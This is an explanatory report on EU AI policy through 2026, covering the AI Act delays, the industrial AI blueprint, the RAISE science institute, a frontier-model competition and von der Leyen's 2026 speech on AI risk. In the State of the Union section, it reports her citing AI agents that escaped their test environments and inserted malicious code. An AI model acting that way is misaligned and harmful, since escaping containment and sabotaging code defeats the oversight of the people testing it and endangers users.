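The Commission adopted the Data Union Strategy, another of von der Leyen's 2024 pledges, on 19 November 2025. It includes plans for more Data Labs, a legal helpdesk for companies that have to apply the EU's Data Act, and safeguards for sensitive industrial data that leaves Europe. The pledge also included a simpler legal framework, which requires legislation, so the Commission proposed a bill on the same day that would merge several data laws into one and loosen parts of the EU's privacy rules.

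A second bill, also from that day, changed the AI Act. The two are known together as the "digital omnibus". Parliament and the Council agreed on the final form of the AI bill in May 2026, with these main dates:

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as in hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
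| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

The bill also moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's direct reach and into the EU's machinery law.

The Commission presents the changes as simplification. Von der Leyen had promised in July 2024 to simplify EU law. Companies had told the Commission that uncertainty and a lack of guidance were the biggest obstacles to applying the Act and were slowing their use of AI. Many member states had not yet named the authorities to enforce the Act, and the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were late. In the Commission's view, keeping the original dates would have imposed duties that companies could not reliably meet and that some governments could not check.

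European Digital Rights, a network of civil society groups, called the omnibus proposals a major rollback of digital protections. The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash* said that the engineering company Siemens had helped "gut" the AI Act. People turned down for a job or a loan by an AI system will wait sixteen months longer for the Act's protections. The timing also looks bad for the Commission, which promised in the Apply AI Strategy to "step up its efforts to secure compliance with the AI Act" and proposed the delay six weeks later. The Commission was also responsible for some of the missing guidance.

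Both charges have some merit, but the charge of a broken promise is weaker than the charge of a retreat. In July 2024, von der Leyen specifically promised to ensure that the AI Act's transparency requirements took effect. The AI omnibus delayed one of them by four months, and only for systems already on sale. She also pledged to enforce the laws on large online platforms, but those are separate laws that the omnibus did not change. The long delay applies to the high-risk rules, about which she had made no specific promise. It is still a large step back from the law as it stood when she was re-elected, and the new ban on sexual images only partly offsets it.

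### The industrial AI blueprint

About a year after adopting the strategy, the Commission received a second plan for much the same purpose. Von der Leyen had appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens's supervisory board, as an unpaid special envoy for industrial AI. The choice drew criticism because of his business interests. In *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission said it had checked for conflicts of interest and that he would suspend his roles at Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai. The Next Web objected that the Commission had not published the assessment, so outsiders could not judge it.

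Snabe's report was due in March 2027, but he presented a first version on 30 November 2026 because AI was advancing so quickly, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026). He warned that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the US and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

The blueprint prioritises six sectors: health, transport, farming and food, defence and space, advanced manufacturing, and robotics. All six were already in the Apply AI Strategy. The missing areas are telecoms, energy, climate, culture and the public sector, although von der Leyen's original promise covered public services as well as industry. Health is the only one of the six that is largely a public service. Von der Leyen said that the sectors with the most to gain were chosen first, and that the list could grow.

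Snabe proposes ten initiatives, each with a goal for 2030 and steps to take within 12 months. They include AI for preventive healthcare and precision farming, a stronger European role in advanced chips, and a larger share of the world's computing capacity. To speed these up, he recommends simpler rules, more data sharing, certification of AI models and targeted financing. The omnibus was also meant to simplify rules, and the Data Union Strategy to increase data sharing, so he evidently thinks those did not go far enough. *Στη φον ντερ Λάιεν η έκθεση για τον μετασχηματισμό οικονομίας και κοινωνίας* (Gaveas, 2026) also lists proposals to reform taxation and the welfare state, which are mostly up to national governments.

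The blueprint is not binding and has no budget of its own. Von der Leyen said Europe's technology sector needs about €500 billion in investment, from rare earths and energy to chips and AI applications, and that most of it must come from private companies. A week earlier, the Commission had proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to help close the gap. The Commission is now reviewing Snabe's recommendations and has asked the public for comments. It plans to assess progress and next steps in March 2027, when his mandate ends.

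## The European AI Research Council and the institute set up in its place

Von der Leyen's third promise was to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool Europe's resources as CERN does. In November 2025, the Commission instead launched a pilot of RAISE, a "virtual institute" that links scientists at existing universities and laboratories. The pilot has €107 million, far less than a laboratory for building advanced AI would need.

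### What a "CERN for AI" would involve

Twelve European countries founded CERN by treaty in 1954 as a common laboratory. None of them could rival American or Soviet physics alone, and many of their best scientists were leaving for the US. Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, think Europe is in a similar position on AI today.

They attribute CERN's success to six features. Its treaty gives it political legitimacy and binds members to long-term funding, so projects can run for decades. It takes only public money and is independent of industry, of any single government and of bodies such as the Commission. Each member country sends one scientist and one political delegate to its governing body. Its people and machines are concentrated in one place. Visiting researchers take what they learn back to their home countries.

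The comparison with CERN has limits because CERN never had to compete with private companies in its field. Companies lead in AI and can offer top researchers millions of dollars in shares.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, worked out in detail what von der Leyen's one sentence could mean. Its first report on the subject was *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues. *CERN for AI* proposed a budget of €30–35 billion over three years to give the institution enough computing power to compete. The institution would have one central site for researchers and up to five separate computing sites.

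Much of their case rests on safety. They argue that making the most capable AI systems safe and reliable is an unsolved scientific problem, and that the EU can't rely on regulation alone or on foreign for-profit companies to solve it. Lawmakers can require a developer to keep a system under control, but someone still has to find out how. The Centre for Future Generations' second report, *Building CERN for AI*, adds that OpenAI itself has said current safety techniques "won't scale" to much more powerful systems.

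The claim that the problem is unsolved is more convincing than the claim that Europe needs a laboratory of this size to solve it. Researchers can do some safety work on smaller or openly available models, and another frontier laboratory could add to the competitive pressure on developers to hurry. But methods that work on small models may fail on large ones, and outsiders can test them on the largest models only if a company gives them access.

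The second report, from early 2025, proposed that in-house teams handle sensitive research and combine new ideas into large systems. Programme directors would also fund outside researchers and have wide freedom to choose projects, as at ARPA, the American defence agency that created the forerunner of the internet. A board of member countries would have ultimate control. The think tank wanted the institution to be a joint undertaking, like EuroHPC, so that it could be founded under existing EU law without a new treaty.

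| | CERN | Centre for Future Generations' proposal | RAISE pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | International treaty | Joint undertaking under EU law | Project within Horizon Europe |
| Location | One main laboratory | One research hub, one to five computing sites | Network of existing institutions |
| Researchers | Own staff and visitors | Own staff and funded outsiders | Staff of existing institutions |
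| Money | Long-term national contributions | €30–35 billion over three years | €107 million |

### From a research council to RAISE

In February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris, von der Leyen said she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI", as Hoos and Irgens recall. The label then spread to other projects, including the gigafactories, though it fits them poorly because a gigafactory has no research programme of its own.

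The Commission introduced the name RAISE two months later in its AI Continent Action Plan and explained the idea more fully in its AI in Science Strategy of 8 October 2025. The strategy covers "AI in science" (the use of AI by researchers in any field) and "science for AI" (research on AI itself, including its safety). Virkkunen called it a step towards a CERN for AI.

By then the emphasis had moved from leading the world in AI to using AI in research. RAISE is also supposed to support frontier AI development, but most of its planned grants are for applying AI in other sciences, such as materials research and climate science.

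Virkkunen and Zaharieva launched the pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025), RAISE will give scientists access to computing power, help them find and fill gaps in their data, train and attract researchers, and coordinate research funding. Science Business (2025), a news service on research policy, listed the main grants:

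- €30 million to develop foundation models, meaning large models that scientists can adapt to many tasks, in areas such as materials science and climate change
- €32 million to automate laboratories
- €30 million for a doctoral network
- €28 million for networks of excellence in materials science, agriculture and environmental science
- €3 million to help set up a secretariat

### How much money RAISE has

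The Commission announced several sums alongside RAISE, and only some of the money belongs to the pilot. All of it comes from Horizon Europe.

| Sum | Purpose | Relation to the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| €107 million | Grants and coordination | The pilot's budget |
| €75 million | Research networks and doctoral training | Part of the €107 million |
| €600 million | Time on the gigafactories for researchers | Separate |
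| Over €3 billion a year | All AI spending in Horizon Europe | Separate, and only a target |

Reports differ on the funding for networks and training. In October 2025, ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches new strategies to lead in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put it at €58 million, the sum of the doctoral network and the networks of excellence in the list above. In November, the Commission put the figure at €75 million without explaining the extra €17 million. The Commission's figure is probably the better guide because it is more recent. The grants in the list add up to €123 million, which suggests that some of them fall partly or wholly outside the pilot.

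The €600 million cannot buy any computing time until the first gigafactories open, which will probably not be before 2028.

The largest of these figures is the least certain. Horizon Europe has €93.5 billion for seven years, or about €13 billion a year, so AI would take more than a fifth of an average year's budget. The programme ends in 2027, which left only two years to reach the target. Its total budget is largely fixed, so a real doubling would leave less money for other research.

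Even the €107 million looks small beside private investment. Jones (2025) pointed out in *Europe funds AI science institute to close gap with US and China* that Nvidia and Deutsche Telekom agreed in the week of the launch to spend €1 billion on expanding a single German data centre. The Centre for Future Generations wanted about 300 times the pilot's budget, though for a much more ambitious institution.

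### The argument over a network

Maria Cristina Russo, a director in the Commission's research department, described RAISE's task as "connecting the dots" between existing scientists. The Commission never intended it to be a single laboratory. Russo said, for example, that a biologist in Copenhagen, a climate scientist in Warsaw and a humanities scholar in Rome should all be able to use world-class AI. She argued that Europe has an opening because the US and China, though strong in AI, have no dedicated strategy for using it in science.

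A network can start without a treaty or a building and can reach researchers in every member state. Thomas Jørgensen of the European University Association noted that some fields mainly need better data, while others need computing power or skilled people. One central laboratory might serve many of these fields badly.

But Jørgensen also complained that RAISE could still be "anything to anybody, a process rather than a structure". Nathan Benaich, an investor and co-author of the annual *State of AI* report, said he had sat through three sessions on RAISE without learning what it concretely was. He considers EU investments in AI 10 to 100 times too small. University associations were more positive. Kurt Deketelaere, of the League of European Research Universities, called the plan "quite visionary", though he and others warned that it would need far more money after the pilot.

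The most detailed criticism came from the Centre for Future Generations' *the RAISE trilemma*, a statement published the day after the strategy. It argues that the EU has to choose between three designs:

- **Support for academic research.** RAISE could give universities the computing power they lack. This fits the current plan best, but foreign companies might reap much of the benefit, because Europe has few AI companies that could turn the results into products.
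- **An agency for breakthrough inventions.** Managers would pick risky projects and change course quickly, as at SPRIN-D, a German innovation agency. The think tank considers a network that decides by consensus too slow for this.
- **A frontier laboratory for trustworthy AI.** This is the full CERN for AI. Training a frontier model takes a team that works closely together and solves problems quickly, which a network cannot provide.

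The think tank was not neutral, because it had been campaigning for the third design. Its claim that trying all three would undercut each of them is hard to test. Even so, €107 million was too little to pay for a frontier laboratory, whichever design was best.

### Where RAISE stands in the EU's plans

The Commission planned to open the €30 million call for foundation models in the first quarter of 2026 and to include most of the other grants in Horizon Europe's programme for 2026 and 2027. Science Business warned that some projects might therefore not start until 2028 or 2029. Thomas Riisgaard Hansen, who runs the Digital Research Centre Denmark, said he wished the money were available "tomorrow". December 2026 is too early to judge RAISE by its scientific results, even if every call opened on time.

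AI changes faster than EU projects do. Anna Kreshuk, a machine learning expert at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, said that Horizon Europe projects running in late 2025 had been defined before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and that researchers had little freedom to change them. Zaharieva accepted the point and said she wanted scientists to be able to change direction during a project.

In October 2025 the Commission was still working out how to govern RAISE. The Centre for Future Generations expected key decisions to need the support of at least 14 member states. That would give governments a say, but it could slow the institute down.

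The Commission wants to expand RAISE in the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which member states have not yet agreed. The next research programme should also include a "moonshot" on forms of AI beyond today's large language models. Liviu Stirbat, who heads the Commission's unit for AI in science, described the aim as "preparing to lead for the next iteration" instead of chasing the present one. This would be a sensible way to avoid a race Europe is losing, if a new approach replaces the current one and today's leading companies don't develop it first.

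### Does RAISE fulfil the promise?

RAISE falls short of what von der Leyen promised. She said she would propose a new body, a European AI Research Council, but RAISE is so far a pilot inside an existing programme. The pilot also falls well short of her promise to "pool all of our resources". The Commission says RAISE will bring together resources from member states and companies, but the pilot's €107 million is EU money.

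RAISE resembles CERN even less. It comes closest to the last of the six features that Hoos and Irgens list, since its networks could spread knowledge between countries. It has no treaty or central laboratory, and it depends on the Commission for money. Hoos and Irgens accuse the Commission of "playing with words" and want a group of willing countries to found a real CERN for AI.

RAISE is so far a modest first step towards what von der Leyen promised. But she wrote only that the approach would be "similar", and she has until 2029 to make a formal proposal. The Commission calls RAISE a pilot that will grow in phases, so it could still become the core of a larger institute.

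### A competition to build a European model

The Commission is pursuing frontier models separately, through the Frontier AI Initiative in the Apply AI Strategy. In February 2026 it launched a competition called the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. According to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), entrants had to propose an open model equivalent in scale to at least 400 billion parameters, the internal numbers adjusted during training. The model was supposed to outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks.

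The winner, announced in June, was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. Domyn's partner is Fraunhofer, a large German research organisation. The consortium will build an open-source model that works in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, promised to release the model within a year (Marchandon, *Italy's Domyn to launch open source frontier AI model within a year*).

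The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for one year, or up to about 750 of the roughly 30,000 GPUs it had running in January 2026. Juijn and colleagues estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on the equivalent of 2,000 to 5,000 newer chips. A full year of computing time partly makes up for the smaller number, and the consortium may have other machines. Still, the prize alone is very unlikely to produce a model that matches the best ones of 2027. A high number of parameters wouldn't guarantee this either, because it only measures size, and a larger model can perform worse than a smaller one with better training.

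An open model that covers every EU language could be useful even if it weren't the best in the world, because public bodies and companies could run it on their own computers and no foreign supplier could withdraw it.

### The 2026 State of the Union address

In her annual speech to Parliament on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen said that "We do not need to be the ones who develop the frontier technology" to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, called this a major shift. A year earlier she had said that "a European AI is crucial for our independence", according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *New Europe must emerge* (2025).

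She also returned to the dangers of advanced AI, which she had raised in 2023 but left out of her 2024 guidelines. She warned that new models could enable hacking on an unprecedented scale, and that models able to improve themselves posed growing dangers. She cited recent incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and inserted malicious code. She said the heads of the most advanced companies were calling for a slowdown on self-improving models, and that "if the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too".

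Her main offer was to bring the leading AI laboratories together to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). Four days before the speech, he urged competing laboratories to slow the growth of their models' capabilities and let outside evaluators work inside their companies. He also wanted an exemption from American competition law so that the laboratories could coordinate. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely.

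Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting and named no companies. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a summary of the speech, also promises further work with like-minded partners on testing models and on early warning. She named Canada and the United Kingdom as partners.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, found von der Leyen "unusually direct" about those risks. He said the EU still lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the most powerful systems, and a plan for systems that nobody can show to be under human control. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's language "copied almost wholesale". Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails while the Commission was loosening digital rules.

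The criticism of the offer to the laboratories is partly justified, because the AI Act already gives the Commission enforcement powers over the most capable models, so it does not have to wait for the laboratories to slow down voluntarily. But in practice those powers reach developers outside the EU only if they want to sell there, so a slowdown would also need agreement among companies and governments elsewhere.

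### Has Europe given up on advanced models?

Some of Europe's best-known AI companies objected to leaving frontier development to others. Politico reported on the dispute in October, in an article summarised by the Chinese news site Guancha. Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, warned that if Europe built applications on foreign models, it would get only what others left over and run a large trade deficit. Jarek Kutylowski of the German translation company DeepL made a similar point about software, saying that companies now spend on AI models some of what they used to pay engineers, so without European models part of that money goes to the US.

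Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal AI company Legora, sided with von der Leyen. He considers it unrealistic to build a competitive frontier laboratory in Europe now and would rather spend the money on getting value out of the technology. Each of these executives has an interest in the outcome, because Mistral and DeepL develop their own models while Legora sells an application.

Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface took a middle position. She thinks Europe doesn't need to win the race to build ever larger models, but does need enough expertise in models and hardware to keep any lead in applying AI. She warned that frontier expertise, including the ability to evaluate other people's models, builds on itself. This matters for von der Leyen's plan because the EU can hardly help to pace the frontier without people who can assess the models.

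In September, von der Leyen said that Europe could gain the most without developing frontier technology. Her critics suggested she went further, but she did not say that Europe should stop trying to develop it. The Commission has also kept the EUROPA project and the gigafactories.

Her remarks on 30 November, when she received the Snabe report, suggest the same. According to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, she said that access to the most advanced models was a question of geopolitical power as well as prosperity. She mentioned American restrictions and Chinese plans for AI exports, and compared reliance on foreign AI to Europe's dependence on imported fossil fuels and raw materials.

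This is also the main weakness of her argument in September. Europe can get the greatest value from other people's models only while it has access to them, and concern about access had already grown by June, when US export controls affected Anthropic's models. According to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026), Snabe considers Europe "far behind" in developing AI but still able to benefit greatly from using it. He nevertheless recommends that Europe build its own language models for research and cybersecurity, where losing access to foreign models could be especially damaging.
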